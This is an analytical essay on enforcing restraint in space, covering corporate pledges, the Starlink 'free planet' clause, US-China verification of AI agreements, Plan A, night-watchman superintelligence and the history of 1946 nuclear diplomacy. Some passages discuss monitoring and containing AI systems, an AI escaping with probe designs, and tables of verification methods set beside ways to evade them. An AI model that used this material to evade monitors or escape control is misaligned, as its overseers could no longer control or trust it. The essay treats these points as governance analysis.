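Elon Musk signed the White House accord as xAI's chief executive. The accord covers how companies train and deploy AI models, and a subsidiary's promise does not ordinarily bind its parent, which here is SpaceX. Even if xAI fully kept its promise, SpaceX could send rockets wherever the US government allowed. SpaceX still needs that government's permission to launch, and the Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what the company does in space.

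The best-known statement about space in SpaceX's contracts is almost the reverse of a restraint pledge. Coverage Critic's *Starlink’s Terms Of Service & Mars* (2020) reproduces the terms that Starlink gave its first test customers. California law governed the service on Earth and the Moon. For service on Mars, or on the way there, the customer agreed that Mars was "a free planet" over which "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty". The parties would resolve any disputes through "self-governing principles" that they would establish in good faith when people settled Mars.

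Salmeri (2020) argues that this clause is void. International law applies on Mars under Articles I and III of the Outer Space Treaty, and the obligations of the United States take precedence over a company's terms of service. Ground Based Space Matters' *Is Mars a "Free Planet," and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?* is more sympathetic to part of it. Mars is probably a free planet in the sense that Article II forbids every country to claim it. But the clause confuses freedom from territorial claims with freedom from supervision. If no government had authority over SpaceX's activities on Mars, none could stop the company from occupying the best sites there.

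The clause had little practical effect in 2020 because nobody was using the internet on Mars. An internet contract is also an unlikely place to find a company's settled policy, and the wording may have been partly a joke. Still, the clause shows how easily a company can write its own view of space law into a contract that its customers accept without reading. It did not commit SpaceX to leave any part of Mars alone.

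### What a space pledge would need

A pledge to follow the restraint rules would first need a trigger that the company could not dispute. The Windfall Clause uses profits as its trigger, but a company that used asteroid metal in its own factories might sell none of it and report no profit until it had outgrown everyone else. Physical events would be better triggers. The pledge could forbid the company to launch anything fast enough to leave the solar system without international approval, or to land machines that can make more than half of their own replacement parts. It could also start with small duties, as the Windfall Clause does with small payments. For example, the company could publish the cargo and destination of every mission beyond the Moon from the day it signed.

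A firm that courts could not restrain might conceal what its AI systems could do, but a large launch would be hard to hide, and the firm might not try. Everyone would then know that it had broken its pledge, but this would not stop the spacecraft.

Somebody would also need the right and the motive to sue. Under the Windfall Clause, the distributor stands to receive hundreds of billions of dollars. But nobody loses money when a company occupies an unowned asteroid, and a judge would struggle to value the harm. The pledge could therefore name a trust whose only task was to enforce it. The trust would need the right to inspect the company's plans and to ask a court to block a launch, because damages awarded afterward can't bring back a probe.

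The company could also hand the trust a large bond, like a tenant's deposit, which it would lose if it broke the pledge. This would work well against a firm that still obeyed judges. But if the firm had only a 2% chance of losing the bond, the bond would have to be worth more than fifty times the gain from a breach to deter it. A firm cannot post a bond worth more than everything it owns. If it expected the asteroids to make it a hundred times richer, it could forfeit the bond and still profit, or take the bond back.

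Judging by what happened to OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's pause, the rule for changing the pledge matters most. If the pledge were a contract, the company could not lawfully rewrite it without the trust's consent. It would still need some flexibility, since a later treaty might allow some mining or some launches. O'Keefe and colleagues faced a similar problem with the Windfall Clause, which a good global tax might one day make unnecessary. They suggested that an independent body could decide when a tax should replace it. A similar body could release a company from its space pledge once enough governments had approved new rules.

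A dominant firm could ignore both the trust and the independent body. But it would have to break a contract openly instead of publishing a revised policy, and some of its staff might refuse to cooperate. A firm that tried to escape the pledge before it was dominant would alarm governments that could still revoke its launch licence. A strict amendment rule is therefore useful mainly as an early warning. If the firm's own AI could do the work of its staff and make it dominant within months, there might be few people left to object and little time to act on the warning.

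The pledge would also have to bind whoever took over the company or its technology. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a firm might escape the Windfall Clause by moving its profits to a related company, so they proposed binding the parent and counting the profits of its subsidiaries. A space pledge would also have to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, or a developer could keep its word while its parent launched the probes. O'Keefe and colleagues were less worried that a firm would sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit and the body distributing the windfall would get its share. That reasoning fails for space, because a company could sell a probe design at full price to an unbound buyer, who would launch the probe. The pledge would have to forbid any transfer of the relevant models, designs and rockets unless the new owner signed too.

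Courts can enforce such a condition against an ordinary buyer by cancelling the sale. They would have much less power over a government that nationalised the company, since it could pass a law to cancel the contract. An AI system that escaped with the designs would not be a legal successor and would have signed nothing.

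## The view that rivals can settle and verify restraint first

A government that can cancel its companies' pledges can also make its own promise to other governments while they can still punish a breach. Some researchers hope that rivals who don't yet know which of them will win the AI race can agree that the winner won't take everything. The rivals would also have to agree on how to check on one another, and set up something that keeps working after the race ends. Most of the detailed proposals are about AI and deal with space only briefly. But the two are hard to separate, because a country that could build superintelligence in secret could probably soon build probes in secret too.

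### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Rivals have a reason to bargain if they prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on all of it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for another reason: winning the race may be much worse than it looks. They oppose the proposal that the United States, as it did with the atomic bomb, should rush to build superintelligence before China does. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and examine what would follow.

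A race could start a war, because a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories first. It would hold back if it hadn't noticed the danger, but in that case it wouldn't be racing. A country that thought it could win might hold back too, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety. Secrecy is unlikely to help, since a project on this scale uses too much electricity and too many chips to hide. Good security might even make an attack more likely, because it would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the research.

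The winner could also lose control of what it had built. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that nobody could catch up, and at that speed its developers would have little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, they would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the few people running the project could take over even a democracy that had won the race.

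Katzke and Futerman summarise the choice with illustrative payoffs, shown here for one of two identical countries.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

They call this a trust dilemma. Each country does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does best to race whatever the other does. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice even for a country with very little trust in its rival. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so the country should hold back whenever q is more than one in nine.

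This depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. A government that had learned to control superintelligence and no longer feared an attack might well value racing alone at more than 10. The two countries therefore have to reach the bargain while both still think racing alone is dangerous.

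Fear that a rival will build superintelligence can outweigh the danger of losing control of it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad as losing control, the United States should build it. An agreement would change the answer only if it reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, a demanding but fairly clear standard for inspections. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

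The argument only partly applies to space. Occupying an asteroid does not disable anyone's nuclear weapons, and a mining robot is unlikely to escape human control and take over the world. A country that took the asteroids while its rival held back might gain a lot, which would make the race for space a prisoner's dilemma. Forethought describes one way everyone could lose such a race, by using much of the stars' energy to make their probes slightly faster than their rivals', but it is unsure how much energy this would waste. Negotiators would therefore do better to tie limits on space to an agreement on AI, so that a country that broke the limits would also risk restarting the more dangerous race for AI.

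An early promise about space might also make the AI race less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. The game's designers thought such a country would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected its autonomy. A promise to leave it a share of the solar system would give it a little more reason not to attack, if it could believe the promise.

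### What inspectors would have to check

Under one draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and bans dangerous research, while letting people keep using existing AI. The coalition would define the limits by the number of computing operations, track AI chips, and check how their owners use them. An agreement that also covered space would have to track the hardware beyond Earth.

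| What to check | Possible methods | How somebody might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, inspectors in chip factories | Hide chips before the count begins |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, spies | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Training runs | Devices that monitor the chips, partial repeats of the computation | Disguise the code, or stay below the limit |
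| Launches | Tracking from the ground and from orbit, inspection of the payload | Call a settlement probe a telescope |
| Industry in space | Telescopes, visits, published cargo lists | Start with a small factory and let it grow |

The methods for AI are better developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared models came from the training it described and that those models have the properties the rules require. They also have to account for all the computing time in the data centres they know about, and make sure there are no large ones they don't know about. A country that passed all four checks could not have used AI chips on a large scale to break the rules.

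Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to verify restraint. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these human sources with little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more research and testing. The human sources work best while many people take part in AI development, but AI may be doing most of that work by the time the technical methods are ready.

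The methods also work only for projects above a certain size. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would intrude on ordinary businesses and perhaps on people's own computers. Developing the AI that could design a self-replicating probe would probably far exceed that limit, but adapting a finished design might not, so inspectors would have the best chance of stopping a probe project early on.

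Even perfect inspections would show only that a country was following the technical rules. If a treaty caps the number of operations in a training run, inspectors can confirm that a model stayed under the cap without knowing that it is designing a spacecraft. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also require widely used models to have training or filters that make them uphold international agreements. Inspectors could then check whether governments had given their AI agents this training as promised.

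Katzke and Futerman think verification has worked best when the banned activity was easy to tell apart from civilian work and the economy did not depend on it. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, which seems optimistic because the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A launch towards another star meets the conditions much better, because it would look unlike ordinary space traffic and no industry depends on it yet. Asteroid mining meets neither condition, so the limit on probes would be far easier to verify than the limit on mining.

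A country that refuses inspection gives others reason to suspect the worst. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can also make refusal itself a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, so inspectors don't always need to find the forbidden object. But this works only if somebody acts on the violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency detects breaches of nuclear agreements and leaves the response to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. A similar agency for space could only report that a dominant actor had broken its promise.

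Some strategists would avoid all this by keeping one country permanently ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong model security. Such a lead might reduce the danger of a race, but it would also produce the kind of actor that the restraint rules have the most trouble binding.

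### How much several checks can achieve together

Inspectors can combine several mediocre checks into a good one if the checks fail independently. Suppose they have five ways to catch a forbidden project, and each catches it 40% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so together they catch it about 92% of the time.

However, the checks may not fail independently. If all five start from the same register of chips, they will all miss any chip that isn't in it. The table shows how much such a shared blind spot matters. Each check still catches 40% of projects overall, so it must catch more than 40% when the blind spot is absent.

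| Chance of a blind spot shared by all five | Success of each check without the blind spot | Success of all five together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 92% |
| 25% | 53% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

More checks of the same kind would not help much. If a forbidden project had a 50% chance of falling in a blind spot that all the checks shared, a hundred checks would still miss half of these projects. One check that failed for different reasons, such as a good spy, could be worth more than all of them. An actor with very capable AI would be unusually good at finding shared blind spots, and it could look for them before it decided whether to cheat.

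The difference could decide whether an actor keeps the rules. In the earlier numerical example, an actor complied if it faced at least a one-in-three chance of punishment. If other governments would act on 40% of the breaches they detected, a 92% chance of detection would mean a 37% chance of punishment, just above that threshold, while a 73% chance of detection would lower it to 29%, which is too little.

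A cheat would also choose the place where detection is least likely. If inspectors catch 92% of misuse in declared data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden one, and the effective detection rate is 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge an inspection system by the weakest of its four tasks, though they add that a cheat could also combine small violations in several places. For space, the weak point is likely to be activity far from Earth. Inspecting every rocket launched from Earth would achieve little if a factory on an asteroid could build and launch its own.

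Adding checks also makes false alarms more likely. If each of five independent checks raises a false alarm in 3% of years, governments will face at least one false alarm in about one year out of seven. They could tolerate that if the response were to request another inspection, but it would be much more worrying if the response were to bomb a data centre.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a bargain is Plan A, the central scenario of *AI 2040* (July 2026). In it, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this scenario but does not predict it.

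*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could do this. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and move them to licensed sites where each side can station auditors. The scenario's researchers estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

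The plan assumes that both governments will cheat with the remaining 1.5%. The researchers calculate that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the agreement has a deadline, which better technology might bring forward. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors cannot rule out that someone is doing so. The two governments therefore let AI progress under a ceiling that they raise together, pause when it is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

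Plan A also tries to keep one side from outgrowing the other by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would rise about ninefold in ten years, and the United States could overpower its rival without having broken any limit on AI. Unmonitored factories on asteroids could upset the balance just as easily, so an agreement that allowed some mining could designate a few asteroids as shared zones and leave the rest alone.

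Two further features would help keep punishment possible. Companies would have to publish their AI research, so they would soon learn of each other's breakthroughs. Each government would also leave its data centres open to attack by the other, an arrangement the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy its computing power, but would lose its own in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had earlier proposed a similar form of deterrence.

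This directly addresses the problem that a promise can outlast the other side's power to punish a breach. Neither government becomes immune to sanctions, because both have agreed to keep their most valuable machines where the other can attack them. The arrangement would stop working if one of them built a large data centre beyond the other's reach, for instance underground or far out in space. A ban on unmonitored industry in space would therefore protect the AI agreement, which would give both sides a much stronger reason to enforce the ban than concern for Article II would.

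The plan would restrain companies and AI systems too. Companies could still train and sell AI, but only in the licensed data centres, under rules that both governments enforced. The AI systems would work behind connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that this would not contain a true superintelligence, so the safeguards have to succeed before anybody builds one.

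### Whether governments would accept it

Plan A says little about how the two governments would settle disagreements. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban. A critic of AI Futures Project objects that agreements usually exist to replace such contests with a procedure, and that no country would expose its economy to a rival without one. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation, and invited people to suggest better structures. The lack of a procedure would be a serious problem for space, since the parties have never agreed on how much mining amounts to appropriation.

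The critic also doubts that mutual vulnerability would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but there is no comparable signal that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts disagree about when one has. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even gain by destroying both sides' data centres. The objection about signals is much weaker for interstellar probes, because a launch is a definite event and the two governments could agree in advance on what speed and direction would count as a violation.

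The bargain also has to suit both sides. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the agreement would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as a way to contain it. Verification could show whether each side was keeping its word, but it could not make the terms acceptable to both sides.

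China might not think it needs a deal. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The author replied that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. That is plausible, and it suggests that the best time to negotiate is when neither side is confident of the outcome. But a crisis could make governments less willing to talk, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely.

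*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes reversibility as one of the plan's aims. Open research fits that aim badly because nobody can make a published discovery secret again. If the agreement collapsed, everyone, including any covert project, would keep what they had learned.

### What Plan A would do with the stars

The settlement of space appears only in a supplement and an epilogue. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team left it out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. This is understandable, but it means the governments in the scenario agree on the limits on AI first and on the ownership of nearly everything else afterwards.

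The epilogue proposes replacing the ban on appropriation with tradable claims on galaxies. The supplement considers releasing the resources in stages, with perhaps 10% at the start, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. This would be a form of restraint, since 90% of the resources would remain off limits for the first century. It would also let people correct mistakes in one round before the next.

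A staged release would help with a problem described in the supplement. If people expect to divide the universe according to their bargaining power, they will spend the critical years trying to increase that power instead of making AI safe. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that sellable claims to space create the same incentive, because whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy up other people's galaxies. It compares these claims to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The paper proposes either banning the sale of claims or opening space in shells 1,000 light years thick, with a new contest or public decision for each shell.

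Someone has to enforce the later rounds. The winners of the first round might use their new resources to take the rest, and by then they could be much stronger than the governments that wrote the timetable. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has the same weakness over a much longer period.

### Talks between the United States and China

Official diplomacy has not come close to settling or verifying restraint. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

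A channel for explaining incidents could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese computer system without orders, or if there were an unplanned launch, a quick explanation might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the channel would not require either country to accept inspectors or give up anything it could use to win. The talks would have to go much further to settle who may do what with the solar system.

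### A night-watchman AI that both sides build

Inspections and vulnerable data centres work only as long as the parties remain roughly equal. A more ambitious idea is for the parties to jointly build something stronger than any of them, whose only task is to hold them to their agreement. The idea is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

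*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies this to international politics (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Its author works on AI safety and wrote it after a week at Forethought, which has not endorsed the proposal. The proposal is designed for a world in which several countries are racing and superintelligence is a year or two away. It also makes the big assumption that researchers have largely learned how to make AI do what they intend.

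The powers would first negotiate a list of the night-watchman AI's duties. They would then build it openly enough for each to confirm that its training followed the list and that nobody had added a secret instruction. The AI would prevent invasions, large biological attacks and the creation of any rival AI that could overpower it. If a country prepared an invasion, the AI would warn its government that the attack would fail, and destroy the weapons if the warning did not work. It would keep improving itself so that other AI systems could also improve without threatening it.

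The night-watchman AI would also block premature claims to space. The author imagines that in 1700 England gave the other great powers all of Canada in return for the whole galaxy except the Earth. Nobody would consider that treaty binding today, because the negotiators did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. If Singapore now bought a large part of the universe and sent probes to settle it, the AI would stop the probes. The author does not say when or how people could start making legitimate claims.

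One reader thought this duty unnecessary because countries ignore absurd claims once circumstances change, as most of the world ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between them. That is a good argument about claims on paper, but it does not apply to a claim backed by self-replicating probes that have already arrived, because later generations might be unable to reverse such a claim.

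A working night-watchman AI would change the inequality for breaking a rule more than any other proposal. Punishment would remain almost certain however far one country pulled ahead of the others, because none could pull ahead of the enforcer. But the parties would have to finish building it before any of them gained a decisive advantage, and a country about to gain one would have little reason to help build something that could stop it.

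The author suggests that the United States and China could each build a system if the powers could not agree on a single one. The Chinese system would monitor the United States and its allies, and the American system would monitor everyone else. Each government would probably trust its own design more than a joint one. But the two systems might reach different conclusions about whether a particular mine broke the rules. The governments, now with superintelligent allies, would then be back to threatening each other.

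### A night-watchman AI on every probe

A single enforcer near the Earth could control launches from the solar system but not what happened at other stars. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that this matters because some disasters could spread across a galaxy, and hundreds of thousands of independent civilisations would each have a chance of causing one. If 300,000 settled systems each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of setting off such a disaster, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 95%.

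In August 2026, Forethought proposed putting a night-watchman AI on every probe, so that each star system would have an enforcer from the start. The proposal develops an idea from the space supplement to *AI 2040*. After a probe arrived, its AI would keep a decisive advantage over the colony that grew up around it by monitoring large factories and any new AI systems. The colonists could run their own affairs, but they could not attack their neighbours, create suffering on an enormous scale or build anything that might destroy the galaxy. They could send out probes only if each carried a copy of the AI.

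The same AI could make agreements possible between people at distant stars. Suppose somebody on Earth and somebody in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources as the other wishes. If one cheats, the other will not find out for more than two million years. A night-watchman AI at each end could check that both promises were kept and enforce them if they weren't. It could also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as scientific research, although Forethought is less sure about that.

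The main attraction for the restraint rules is that one rule at launch would govern everything afterwards. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the approved night-watchman AI was on board and that nobody could remove it, rather than predict what a probe's descendants would do in ten thousand years. Forethought would delay expansion until people had agreed on the rules, so the limit on probes would come first, and the night-watchman AI would be the condition for lifting it.

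### Objections to a permanent enforcer

A jointly built enforcer might preserve a bad set of rules forever. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress that nobody today can foresee, while dangerous actors will find a way round rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought replies that the final version should wait for long reflection, and that the AI could accept new rules from a legitimate authority. The earlier night-watchman proposal would require a consensus of the major powers for any change. It doesn't name those powers, in case the United States and China are no longer important in a century. But each major power would then have a veto, so a bad rule could survive for as long as one of them benefited from it.

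A flaw could be just as lasting. If every probe carried an identical AI, one design mistake could leave every colony with a defective enforcer. Using different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one is defective. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every colony's enforcer is flawed. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one is. Ten designs are safer if a flawed AI would harm only its own colonies, but one design is safer if a single unguarded colony could destroy the galaxy. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off and offers no way to avoid it.

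Enforcement would also require extensive surveillance. Under Plan A, governments could in principle read almost anything people did with AI. The plan's critic notes that the strictest privacy guarantee would cover the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more privacy, and that the alternatives would leave people even more exposed. Unlike a human inspector's memory, a night-watchman AI's record of everything unrelated to the rules could be erased by its operators, but people would still have to trust that this happened. Forethought says that nobody should trust a present-day government with such power, and that it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the agreed prohibitions.

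Negotiations also depend on what happens if they fail. On Earth, a night-watchman AI could ban war and leave everybody with what they already own, so the fallback would be fairly clear. One reader of the earlier proposal observed that unclaimed resources in space have no such starting point. The powers would have to decide difficult questions of ownership before they built the AI, although the idea was to postpone them.

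The restraint rules could supply the missing fallback. Nobody could take a celestial body or send a settlement probe until the powers agreed on something else. The major spacefaring nations and many smaller states have already accepted the ban on taking celestial bodies by joining the Outer Space Treaty.

However, this kind of fallback favours whoever is content to wait. A power that expected to gain from delay could block every proposal for sharing the stars, and one that expected to win the race might refuse to join at all, because it would give up more than the others.

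One critic of the bargain fears that if China received a share of the galaxies to govern as it liked, a dictator might gain power over as many as 10⁵² future people, and the agreement would protect his rule. Defenders of Plan A point to its universal bans on slavery and torture, and compare it with the religious toleration that ended many wars in which each side thought the other's victory intolerable. The comparison is limited because religions changed over the centuries, whereas a ruler with loyal AI might be able to keep his subjects' beliefs fixed. A staged release would reduce the risk, since a dictator would at first receive only part of the first 10%. Refusing to bargain would not remove the risk, because the dictator might win the race and take everything.

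Another reader of the night-watchman proposal doubted that AI would add much to the commitments states could already make. Governments could agree today to attack with nuclear weapons any one of them that broke a certain rule. The reader thought they don't do so because they don't know what they want to commit to, and that better technology would not change that. They have also rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could find some. The reader conceded that an enforcer unable to abuse its power might be a real improvement.

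This view is reasonable if the powers remain roughly equal. The United States and China could ban settlement probes now, watch each other's launches and threaten to retaliate, all without superintelligence. But the threat would no longer deter a country that could survive or prevent the retaliation. A night-watchman AI that worked could still stop that country's launch, though both governments would have to give up their power to stop the AI before they had seen how it behaved.

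## How powerful states have treated rules they could break

American leaders faced a similar choice in 1946, when they had to decide whether to put their atomic bombs under international control before they knew whether the controls would work. No other country had the bomb until August 1949, and some American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built one. If states broke rules whenever they could escape punishment, the United States should have done so in those years.

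A strong state can escape an inconvenient rule without breaking it. It can withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, or reinterpret the rule to permit what it wants to do. A dominant actor might therefore get most of what it wanted in space without openly breaking the Outer Space Treaty.

### Why the United States did not attack

The UN Charter, in force since October 1945, lets a state use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A surprise American attack on Soviet nuclear sites would have broken that rule, but the United States could have vetoed any response by the council. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, name Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell,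 a pacifist for much of his life, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

The monopoly was weaker than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives these figures for the American stockpile:

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

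Until mid-1948, the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. When LeMay ordered a simulated attack late that year, half the bombs would have missed their targets by almost two miles or more.

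The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. American intelligence thought it could overrun continental Europe in six months, and some analysts thought two months. The Soviet Union could not punish the United States at home, but it could have taken most of the countries that the United States wanted to protect. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. According to the report, the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40% of its industry, but the bombing might strengthen the population's will to fight.

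American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that Soviet uranium was too poor and Soviet industry too crude for quick success. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. A government that expects to stay ahead for another seven years has little reason to start a war now, so American restraint rested partly on a mistaken forecast.

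Principle probably played a part too. Gentile notes that advocates of preventive war often spoke cryptically because Americans believed their country should never strike first. In 1950, the head of the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as commander of its war college after Anderson publicly recommended attacking the Soviet Union. President Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." But this is weak evidence of what he would have done with a better arsenal. In September 1948, he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons if war came, and he told his defence secretary he would give the order if necessary.

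Any of these reasons might have been enough on its own, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The timing of public support for preventive war is a reason not to rely on principle. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, that support grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and an attack had become more dangerous. Americans seem to have been more willing to strike first when they were afraid than when they could do so with impunity. A dominant actor that felt secure might therefore leave others alone for years, then turn on them when it thought its lead was in danger.

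Some officers tried to make a first strike compatible with the rule against aggression. Anderson argued that a country commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for another's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is defence. In 1947, a board that had evaluated the Bikini atomic tests similarly proposed revising the definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the proposal to the White House without arguing against it, with the relevant paragraphs marked for the president's attention. It never became policy, but if Truman had accepted it, he could have ordered a surprise attack while insisting that the United States still obeyed the Charter.

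### The offer to give up the bomb

While some officers were planning attacks, American diplomats offered to give up the country's monopoly on atomic bombs. In March 1946, a State Department committee proposed that a United Nations agency own all material that could be used to make a bomb and run every dangerous facility. The agency would spread its reactors and factories among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, as the proposal is known, relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

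Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, made the plan tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with no great-power veto. On 14 June 1946 he presented his version as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

The two sides disagreed about who should go first. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States could keep making bombs until the final stage, when it would give them up. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each state would punish violations under its own laws.

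Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the American proposal plainly unfair. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the United States did not know how far Soviet science had advanced or how much uranium the Soviets had. The United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit halfway and kept both its bombs and what it had learned.

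In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances. The original report seems to have been a sincere proposal. But by the middle of that year, the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control, and both it and the Soviets were negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

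A fairer timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet nuclear sites as targets for American bombers. Baruch's dispute over the veto was largely irrelevant, since any country could have gone to war over a violation whatever the Security Council decided.

The leader in an AI race could make a similar offer about space. It might propose that everyone open their launch sites to inspectors immediately, but that it keep its own ability to launch probes until the last stage, when its rivals might no longer be able to make it keep its promise.

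### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range missiles. From 1974, each country could have only one site, with up to 100 interceptors. The idea was that neither would dare attack first if it could not shield itself from retaliation. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

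The American government first tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1985, the Reagan administration announced a reading that would have allowed it to develop and test new kinds of defences in space. Leading senators objected that this was not the treaty the Senate had approved, and Congress blocked money for such tests. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

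On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and within days builders started work on interceptor silos in Alaska.

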